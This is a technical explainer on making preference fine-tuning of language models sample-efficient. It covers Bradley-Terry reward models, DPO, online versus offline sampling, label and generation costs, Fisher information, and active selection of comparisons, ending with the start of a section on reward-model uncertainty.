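# Sample-efficient preference fine-tuning of language models

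## How preference fine-tuning works and what it costs

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. By then, the developer has trained the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and has usually fine-tuned it on example answers so that it replies to a question instead of continuing with more questions. Unlike example answers, comparisons identify some responses as worse than others, even when all of them are more or less acceptable.

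Each such judgement is called a comparison, or preference label. The annotator who makes it can be a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a program that imitates a person. The model in training is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The best-known version of the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

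Each response costs money, and so does each comparison between responses. Methods for training an equally good model with fewer responses or comparisons differ considerably, but nearly all of them modify the same short chain of equations, which starts with a statistical model of choice and ends with a training loss.

### Origins, and the place of preference data in 2026

The technique began with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the score. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Training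 on Atari games used 5,500 comparisons and had mixed results. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no score, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

The method was designed from the start to need few labels, and people judged under 1% of what the agents did. The team also tried picking the clips on which several reward networks disagreed, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and the team concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. These costs don't carry over to language models, because the contractors in 2017 answered in three to five seconds, while somebody who has to read two long answers may need minutes.

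OpenAI applied the idea to language models in 2019, and it was later used for summarisation, for the instruction-following model InstructGPT in 2022 and for ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026) divides the training that follows pretraining into fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this third, newer method, a program checks each response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, so a judgement costs almost nothing. Most new work and a growing share of the computation now go into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

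Preference data is still used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, format, the helpfulness of an open-ended answer, and the character of an assistant. Developers often combine preference-based rewards with rewards for answers that a program can check. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through a final stage that mixed reasoning problems with rewards learned from preferences. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) put mathematics problems with checkable answers and ordinary chat prompts into the same training batches. The resulting model did better on open-ended chat than one trained on the preference-based reward alone.

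### From a choice to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. The probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

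If two answers have rewards 3 and 2, the difference is 1, and the annotator picks the better answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With equal rewards the probability is 50%, with a difference of 2 it is 88%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

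The formula is a convenient approximation. For example, it implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference grows, but a tired annotator can click the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

Nobody observes the rewards, so the standard procedure estimates them. The developer takes a copy of the language model, replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number, and trains this explicit reward model $r_\phi$ to make the recorded choices probable. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ the loss is

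$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the network scores the annotator's preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger.

### The KL penalty and the best possible policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy $\pi$ to produce responses that score well, but charges it for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

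$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Because the average runs over the policy's own responses, a reinforcement learning algorithm has to keep generating new ones as the policy changes, which adds a lot of computation.

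The problem has an exact solution. Bring both terms under one average and the objective for a prompt becomes $-\beta$ times the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Divide it by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, and call the result $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

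The objective is then $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

If the two answers above were the only possible ones and the reference policy gave them equal probability, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ would give the better answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the odds in favor of the better answer would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. With a weak penalty, the policy almost always gives the answer with the modestly higher reward, even if the reward model scored it higher by mistake.

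### From the optimum to DPO

Knowing the formula for $\pi^*$ does not let anyone compute it, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by turning the formula inside out. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the language model, the one that gives Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) its name:

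$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ now takes the place of the reward and is usually called the implicit reward. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. To express a reward difference of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has to shift the relative odds of the two responses by the same factor of 22,000. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, this shift is only about 5% per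 token if it falls entirely on one 200-token response.

DPO needs no separate reward model and, in its original form, no sampling during training. It is guaranteed to have the same optimum as the RLHF objective if annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons determine the reward for every prompt and response. A real dataset determines the reward only for the labeled responses, and Lanchantin and colleagues point out that no theorem establishes how much a fall in the DPO loss raises the expected reward. Experiments are needed to show whether an explicit reward model handles unseen responses better.

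### When the responses are drawn

The DPO loss works with response pairs from any source, so a developer can decide how often to generate new ones. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the options with a single number, $s$. They train one copy of the model and use a second copy, on separate hardware, to generate responses. The second copy receives the current weights from the first every $s$ training updates.

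| Regime | When responses are drawn |
|---|---|
| Offline ($s = \infty$) | Once, before training |
| Iterative | In a few rounds, each after a full pass over the prompts |
| Semi-online ($s$ = 5, 10 or 100 in their experiments) | Every few updates |
| Online ($s = 1$) | At every update, from the current policy |

In online training, new responses arrive without labels, which either people or a model can supply. Lanchantin and colleagues used an existing reward model to score each new batch and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, which required no new human judgement. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), the annotator compares two new responses to each of 64 prompts before each update of the models. If people did this, training would have to wait for them.

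A 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues showed why it can help to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. The early clips had contained too little of the behaviour that the agent later developed.

### Three budgets

The "sample" in "sample-efficient" can mean a preference comparison or a generated response. The label budget is the number of comparisons a developer may buy, and the sampling budget is the number of responses the model may generate during training. A third budget, for computation, covers updates to the policy and any reward model.

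A method can need fewer labels but generate more responses. Offline DPO with 1,000 labels needs 2,000 responses, two per comparison. The online procedure of Asghari and colleagues draws sixteen responses to each prompt and sends two of them, picked at random, to the annotator. It uses the reward model to choose further pairs from the sixteen for updating the policy. It then draws sixteen responses to each of an equal number of new prompts, which get no labels, so it generates 32 responses per label. If it matched the offline model with 250 labels, it would use three quarters fewer labels but generate 8,000 responses, four times as many.

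Computation can increase even when the number of labels stays the same. Asghari and colleagues also tested an iterative scheme, in which the reward model and the policy restart from their initial weights each round and train on all the data collected so far. At 25,600 prompts per round, their 200,000 prompts make about eight rounds. The last round takes as much training as a single offline run, and all eight take about four and a half times as much. Shorter rounds produce better models but require even more training.

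### What labels and responses cost

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading language model costs under a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 for labour alone, based on crowdwork from 2022. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses a lower figure of 50 cents to a dollar, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports paying between 10 and 70 cents per pair.

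| Estimate | Human comparison (US dollars) | Model label (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert | 1 or more, at times above 10 | under 0.01 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 1.30–1.55 | 0.010–0.019, including the responses |
| *Balancing the Budget* | 0.50–1.00 | 0.001–0.01 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 0.10–0.70 | – |

Estimates of what human annotation costs span two orders of magnitude, so a claim that a method saves a given sum depends heavily on the annotators it assumes. In most of these estimates, human annotation costs about a hundred times as much as model annotation. It is also slow. The Skywork team had fewer than twenty annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week and worked for about nine months. Lambert's example of a small vendor contract costs about 500,000 dollars and lasts about six weeks, and the buyer should expect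 to throw away much of the early data.

These prices limit the size of preference datasets. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) notes that established collections often hold only a few tens of thousands of expert-labelled pairs. Banerjee and colleagues list 18,000 pairs for HelpSteer3, 45,000 for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 93,000 for a set of Reddit summaries. The Stanford Human Preferences set has 385,000, but its preferences come from the scores of Reddit comments rather than from paid labellers. Larger collections rely on automation. Fewer than 500,000 of Skywork's pairs went through full human verification, while an automatic process curated tens of millions more.

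Training can be cheap compared with human labels. *Balancing the Budget* reports fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 10,000 fixed examples in about an hour, on a graphics processor that rents for 1.75 dollars. When the responses have to come from the changing policy, generating them becomes the main expense. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, attribute this to each update making the earlier responses stale, so the system generates new ones instead of reusing them. A model also writes one token at a time, and in a synchronous system the whole batch waits for its longest response.

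*RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF. The other measurements come from reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports the lowest share, at least 50%, for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with a limit of 32,000. Ordinary chat answers are far shorter, so the RLHF figure is the better guide for preference fine-tuning.

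In the example of the 250 labels, the money saved depends on the annotator. With human annotators at 1.30 dollars per label, the 750 labels saved are worth 975 dollars. Banerjee and colleagues paid under 16 dollars to generate more than 100,000 conversations, each with two candidate answers, so the 6,000 extra responses would cost perhaps 40 cents if they are short and come from a small model. Their model judge voted 32 times on every pair, for about a cent per pair, and at that price the 750 labels are worth only 7.50 dollars. With one vote per pair, they are worth around 23 cents, which is less than the extra responses cost.

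### Simulated annotators and win rates

Research on label efficiency itself requires many labels. At $1.30 per comparison, one run through the 200,000 training prompts used by Asghari and colleagues would cost $260,000, and tuning settings or trying a second method would require more runs. Most studies therefore use a simulated annotator. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses, converts the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and draws the choice at random with that probability. They deliberately use a much smaller policy, with 9 billion parameters, because human preferences are presumably more complex than anything the policy can represent, and the simulator should be too.

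How well results from simulated feedback carry over to people is less certain. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on one task where human feedback did better. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early feedback simulator for language models, produced judgments that closely matched those of human annotators and similarly favored long answers and lists, but the best training settings differed between simulated and human feedback. A simulator that draws its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula also satisfies exactly the assumption the learner relies on, which real annotators may not.

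Studies usually report the outcome as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to another model's or to a fixed reference answer. A rate of 50% means parity with that opponent. Studies calculate win rates differently, which can change the result. Banerjee and colleagues count wins over 2,048 prompts, randomising the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour a position. Asghari and colleagues average the simulator's preference probabilities over 1,000 prompts. If a model's every response beats the opponent's by a reward of 0.2, the model scores 55% on the averaged measure but 100% with a judge that always names the higher-scoring response.

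The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge against two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, the two authors agreed only 60% of the time, less often than the judge agreed with either of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the judge is about as reliable as one more person on questions where people often disagree.

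A model's win rate can depend heavily on the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4 compare the same trained model with the same opponent. One version gave the trained model a win rate of 83.1%, and the other gave it 60.1%. Win rates are comparable only when the judge, the opponent and the prompts are the same.

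## How much one comparison tells the learner

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another as a function of the difference in their rewards, called the pair's quality gap. The model also determines how precisely the gap can be estimated from recorded choices. The amount of information a label gives the learner therefore depends on the size of the gap.

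### The information in a single label

Let $\Delta$ be the quality gap and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the probability that the annotator picks the first response. Write $y = 1$ if that happens and $y = 0$ otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is $y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$. Because $dp/d\Delta = p(1-p)$, its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ simplifies to $y - p$. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how sharply data determine an unknown quantity:

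$$I(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

Information adds up over independent labels, so $n$ labels at the same gap give an estimate with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

| Quality gap | Better response wins | Information per label | Standard error after 400 labels | Labels needed to put the estimate two standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 | – |
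| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.11 | about 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.24 | about 10 |

With 400 labels, a developer can estimate a gap near 0 to within about ±0.1, but a gap of 3 only to within about ±0.24. At a gap of 3, around 19 of the 400 labels favour the worse response. The estimate depends on that small count, so if five more of the 400 labels favoured the worse response, it would fall from 3 to 2.75.

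The last column reverses the order. When the gap is 3, about ten labels are enough to establish which response is better (the approximation is rough for so few), while a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,600. Close pairs are therefore the most informative about the size of a gap, but they require the most labels to establish its sign. Much of the disagreement about which pairs to label arises because some methods try to learn the size and others only the sign.

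### Pairs that share features

In practice, nobody labels the same pair 400 times, so a reward model has to apply what it learns from one pair to others. Most of the theory describes this with a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ features (numbers) that describe a prompt and response, and $\theta$ is the unknown weights. The features could be the output of a language model's last layer before the reward is computed. A comparison then depends only on the feature difference $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, and the quality gap is $z^\top\theta$.

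As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out, this makes preference learning a logistic regression, and the information in a set of labels becomes a matrix:

$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

The first factor favours pairs with an uncertain outcome, and the second favours pairs whose features differ a lot and in varied ways. The inverse of $M$ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so the variance of the predicted gap for any pair is about $z^\top M^{-1} z$.

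Suppose a learner estimates the weights of two features from 100 labels. Each labeled pair differs by 1 in a single feature, and the two responses are close enough that the label carries information of 0.25. If all 100 pairs differ in the first feature, the learner gets no information about the second weight. With a 90–10 split, the standard errors of the two weights are 0.21 and 0.63. With an even split, both are 0.28.

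Experimental design, a branch of statistics, offers several ways to score such choices. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $M$, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around $\theta$. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $z^\top M^{-1} z$ over all pairs, so it targets the worst-predicted gap. In the example, the even split is better by both criteria, since it raises the determinant from 56 to 156 and lowers the largest variance from 0.4 to 0.08. In ordinary linear regression the two criteria always give the same design, as Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1960. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this link, computing a D-optimal set of queries to bound the worst-case variance.

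Preferences add a circularity, because $p_i$ depends on the weights that the labels are used to estimate. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) therefore calls designs only "locally" optimal, meaning optimal for one assumed value of the parameters. Shen and colleagues plug in the current model's estimate of each $p_i$, collect a batch of labels, retrain and repeat.

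They tested eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and an existing reward model as the annotator. In each round, a rule selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. Reward models trained on pairs selected by the D-optimal rules ranked unseen responses most accurately and varied least between runs. These rules worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Retraining takes little compute here because the reward model being trained is a small network on top of stored features.

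### What uniform sampling can miss

Most developers draw prompts at random from a pool. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that this can leave a shortfall that extra labels do not remove while the budget stays far below the number of prompts. They measure a policy $\pi_T$ trained on $T$ labels by its worst prompt:

$$R(T) = \max_x \max_y \big[\, r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,\pi_T(x)) \,\big]$$

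The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry annotators and a reward linear in known, fixed features. The learner draws prompts uniformly, fits the weights by maximum likelihood, and then always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. Under these assumptions, $R(T)$ stays above a constant with high probability on some problems with far more than $T$ prompts.

The proof builds such a problem from two features. There are $N$ prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always better. The feature difference is $(1, 0)$ for every prompt except one, where it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the quality gap is $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. A learner that never draws the exceptional prompt sees only wins along the first feature, puts all the weight on that feature, and predicts a gap of $-\alpha/2$ for the prompt it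 missed.

In the 2024 version of the proof, Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, so annotators almost never err. The failure then happens with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$. With $N = 10{,}000$ prompts and $T = 100$ labels, that is at least 98%, and the policy loses 9.2 points of reward on the exceptional prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The theorem is therefore relevant to rare prompts that need features the other prompts don't use, such as an unusual safety request, but it provides little information about average quality.

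Their remedy, Active Preference Optimization (APO), keeps a running version of the information matrix, $H_t$, with a small constant added to the diagonal to make it invertible. It selects for labelling the prompt and pair with the largest $\sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1} z}$, the standard error of the predicted gap. In the two-feature problem, this rule selects the exceptional prompt by the second label at the latest. One correct label of each kind is then enough to recover the true weights exactly, provided their overall length is known.

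In general, APO's shortfall is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, up to logarithms, and no method can do better than $d/\sqrt{T}$ on every problem. The constant $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the smallest $p(1-p)$ that the assumptions allow. It is 22 if gaps can reach 3, but at least 10,000 in the example with 10,000 prompts. In that example, the guarantee is too weak to be useful at 100 labels, even though the rule succeeds.

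APO also did well in experiments on small models. When GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, a reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 available comparisons, selected by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a test on Anthropic's dialogues with a 2-billion-parameter model, the policy trained on APO's selections beat the one trained on random selections on 60% of prompts. For that test, the team had filled more than half of the training pool with pairs whose rewards differed by less than 1, which they expected to hurt random selection. APO's advantage could be smaller on an ordinary pool.

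### Width and position

APO selects comparisons only by how uncertain the predicted gap is. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong criterion for learning preferences, and that D- and G-optimal designs have the same problem. Suppose the confidence interval for one pair's gap runs from 0.5 to 3.5, and another's from −0.3 to 0.5. A G-optimal rule would label the first pair next because its interval is much wider. But that interval lies entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which response in the first pair is better, while the second pair is still undecided.

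Their test case has $d$ pairs, each with its own feature. The gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A G-optimal rule labels all pairs about equally often until the last pair's sign is clear, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. A rule that drops each pair once its sign is clear needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two-standard-error figures in the table above give roughly 200,000 labels for the G-optimal rule and 3,600 for the rule that drops pairs.

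Zhao and Jun turn the idea into two algorithms. The simpler one is greedy. It labels the pair with the largest

$$D_t(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta_t|$$

where $D_t(z)$ is half the width of the confidence interval and $\hat\theta_t$ the current estimate of the weights. The expression is the distance by which the interval would have to shrink to clear zero. For the two pairs above it is −0.5 and 0.3, so the rule picks the second.

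The other algorithm works in rounds and has a guarantee. After a warm-up on a G-optimal design, each round computes how to spread labels over the pairs, collects them, re-estimates the weights, drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, and then halves the threshold. When no pairs remain, the algorithm collects fresh labels for everything it has queried and fits the final model to those alone, because its confidence bound does not hold for data chosen based on earlier answers. This last step doubles the total number of labels.

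With a chosen probability, the final model orders every pair correctly. The leading term in the number of labels is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}, \qquad H(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z\, p_z(1-p_z)\, z z^\top$$

where $\lambda_z$ is the share of labels that goes to pair $z$. Without the denominator, this would be a G-optimal design. Dividing by the squared gap makes the bound small for easy problems and large for those with many near-ties. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method can do much better on this term as long as the gaps are moderate. If none exceeds 3, any method with a 5% chance of failure needs at least about $0.77\rho^*$ labels.

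The warm-up needs too many labels for the bound to be useful in practice. For 15 features, 100 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about five million warm-up labels. In a synthetic test of that size, Zhao and Jun used 75 instead and gave up the formal guarantee. With budgets of about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, the modified algorithm settled more of the 100 pairs than five other methods did.

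Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on real data, using Anthropic's comparisons, fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter model and batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained with the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with random choice, APO, a D-optimal rule or two other baselines. The D-optimal rule started well and then stalled, while a rule that always picked the smallest estimated gap started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun give no overall percentage of labels saved. They also had each reward model pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two independent reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule's picks scored higher than those of all five baselines, with the smallest margin over the D-optimal rule, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

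Ordering every pair is a debatable goal. Zhao and Jun object that the shortfall used by Das and colleagues does not count errors among the runners-up, and a reward model that trains a policy has to rank more than the winner. Yet a pair with a gap of 0.1 can take 1,600 labels to order, and getting it wrong lowers the policy's reward on that pair by at most 0.1 points. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a reward model's accuracy matters for the model trained on it. Later evidence on pairs with a wide quality gap suggests that the closest pairs are often not the most useful for training a policy.

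### Asking for more than a choice

A comparison carries at most one bit, and a predictable one carries less: about 0.28 bits at a gap of 3. A ranking of four responses can carry up to $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits, since there are 24 possible orders. The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest:

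$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise comparisons, but these aren't independent, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. When the responses are equally good, a ranking of $K$ carries as much Fisher information as $2(K - 1 - \tfrac12 - \dots - \tfrac1K)$ separate comparisons, which is 3.8 for four responses and 5.4 for five. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asserts, without measurements, that ranking five responses is faster than labelling all ten pairs. That is probably true, but ranking saves time only if it is faster than labelling five or six pairs.

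Ranking four responses may well be faster than judging 3.8 separate pairs if reading takes most of the time. The annotator reads about half as many responses, and the model generates about half as many. But sorting four responses can take up to five pairwise judgements, so the advantage shrinks for short answers that are hard to tell apart. An alternative is to choose pairs one after another. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) does this with a method based on Swiss tournaments, in which players with similar records meet, and reports better annotations than other schemes when the budget is small.

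D-optimal designs also extend to rankings, but the number of possible groups can be very large. A pool of 100 responses contains 3.9 million groups of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the computation manageable by searching a random subset of the groups at each step.

Annotators can also say how much better one response is. Suppose they perceive the true gap plus logistic noise, as in one derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, and report the result on a graded scale. The information per answer cannot exceed 1/3, however fine the scale. For a close pair, that is at most a third more than a plain choice gives. At a gap of 3 it is up to seven times as much, so grades add the most when the gap is large. The calculation assumes that all annotators use the scale in the same way, which is doubtful.

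*ResponseRank* (2025) uses outside signals such as response time, rather than grades, to estimate how strong a preference is. A quick answer suggests a strong preference. *ResponseRank* uses the signal only to rank comparisons by strength, whereas earlier methods assumed that response time related to strength in the same way across all the data.

The best evidence on annotator time comes from a study of critiques, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Annotators compared two long answers about a document, marked the passages they liked or disliked, and gave reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison, probably because annotators had to read both answers closely anyway. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version was treated as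 preferred to the one before it.

Human judges gave the model trained on these rewrites an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on plain comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The extra 9% of annotator time seems worthwhile, but the study was small. It used one model size, 8 billion parameters, and 263 human judgements on 40 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in ratings was 4 to 247 points.

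The gain also did not come mainly from having more pairs. Stepwise rewriting produced 1,303 pairs, but a model trained on just 277 pairs of original and fully rewritten answers reached 1612, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The overhead would also be worse for ordinary chat, where a comparison can take ten seconds and marking passages would take longer than choosing an answer.

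### When the features change

All the matrices above are computed with a fixed $\phi$. Zhao and Jun froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top of it, partly so that their theory would apply. Das and colleagues acknowledge that in practice developers also need to train the rest of the network. Each update then changes the feature differences of every pair, including those already labelled, so a matrix summed from the old differences no longer describes what the model has learned.

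Frozen features can also make the model's uncertainty look too low. If the network gives a sound proof and a subtly flawed one the same features, then $z = 0$, the predicted variance is zero, and neither APO nor a D-optimal rule will ever select the pair for labeling. Training the whole network on such pairs might teach it to tell them apart. Shen and colleagues recompute the last-layer features after each round of training, which helps with the part of the network they train, but that part still needs informative stored features as input.

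DPO departs further from the linear model because its implicit reward depends on all the weights of the policy. *ActiveDPO* describes linear rewards as a restrictive assumption of some existing selection methods. Das and colleagues extend APO to general classes of reward functions, with a shortfall that still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their bound replaces the number of features with two measures of the class's complexity, which are hard to evaluate for a large network. Practical methods instead estimate a neural reward model's uncertainty directly, for example from the disagreement between several copies.

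## Estimating what a reward model does not know

A reward model may predict that annotators will split evenly between two responses either because many labels show the responses to be equally good or because its training data contains nothing like them. More labels help only in the second case. The uncertainty that more labels would remove is called epistemic, and the rest, which comes from noise in the annotators' choices, is called aleatoric.

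### Why a 50% prediction is ambiguous

Suppose two answers are equally good. After 400 labels, which cost $520 at $1.30 each, the developer knows that annotators split 50–50, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Another 400 labels would cut the error to 1.8 points and leave the prediction at 50%. A rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% would keep choosing this one until the budget ran out. Most pools offer each pair only once, but near-ties can waste the budget there too. A model that has correctly learned that annotators have no preference between paraphrases will predict 50% for every new pair of paraphrases, so the rule will keep selecting those pairs.

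Labels on close pairs carry the most Fisher information about the gap, but the value of that information depends on how uncertain the current estimate is. If the estimated gap has variance $v$, one more label at a gap of 0 reduces it to about $v/(1+v/4)$. If the variance starts at 1, the first label lowers it by 0.2. After 400 labels the variance is about 0.01, and the next label lowers it by 0.000025, about 8,000 times less.

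*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators from ETH Zurich, gives the standard way to separate the two. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the annotator picks the first response if the reward model's true weights are $\theta$, and average over all the weights that remain plausible given the data. The variance of the next label $Y$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]$$

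The first term is epistemic and the second is annotator noise.

| What the learner believes | Prediction | Epistemic part | Annotator noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ is certainly 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| $p$ is 5% or 95%, equally likely | 50% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

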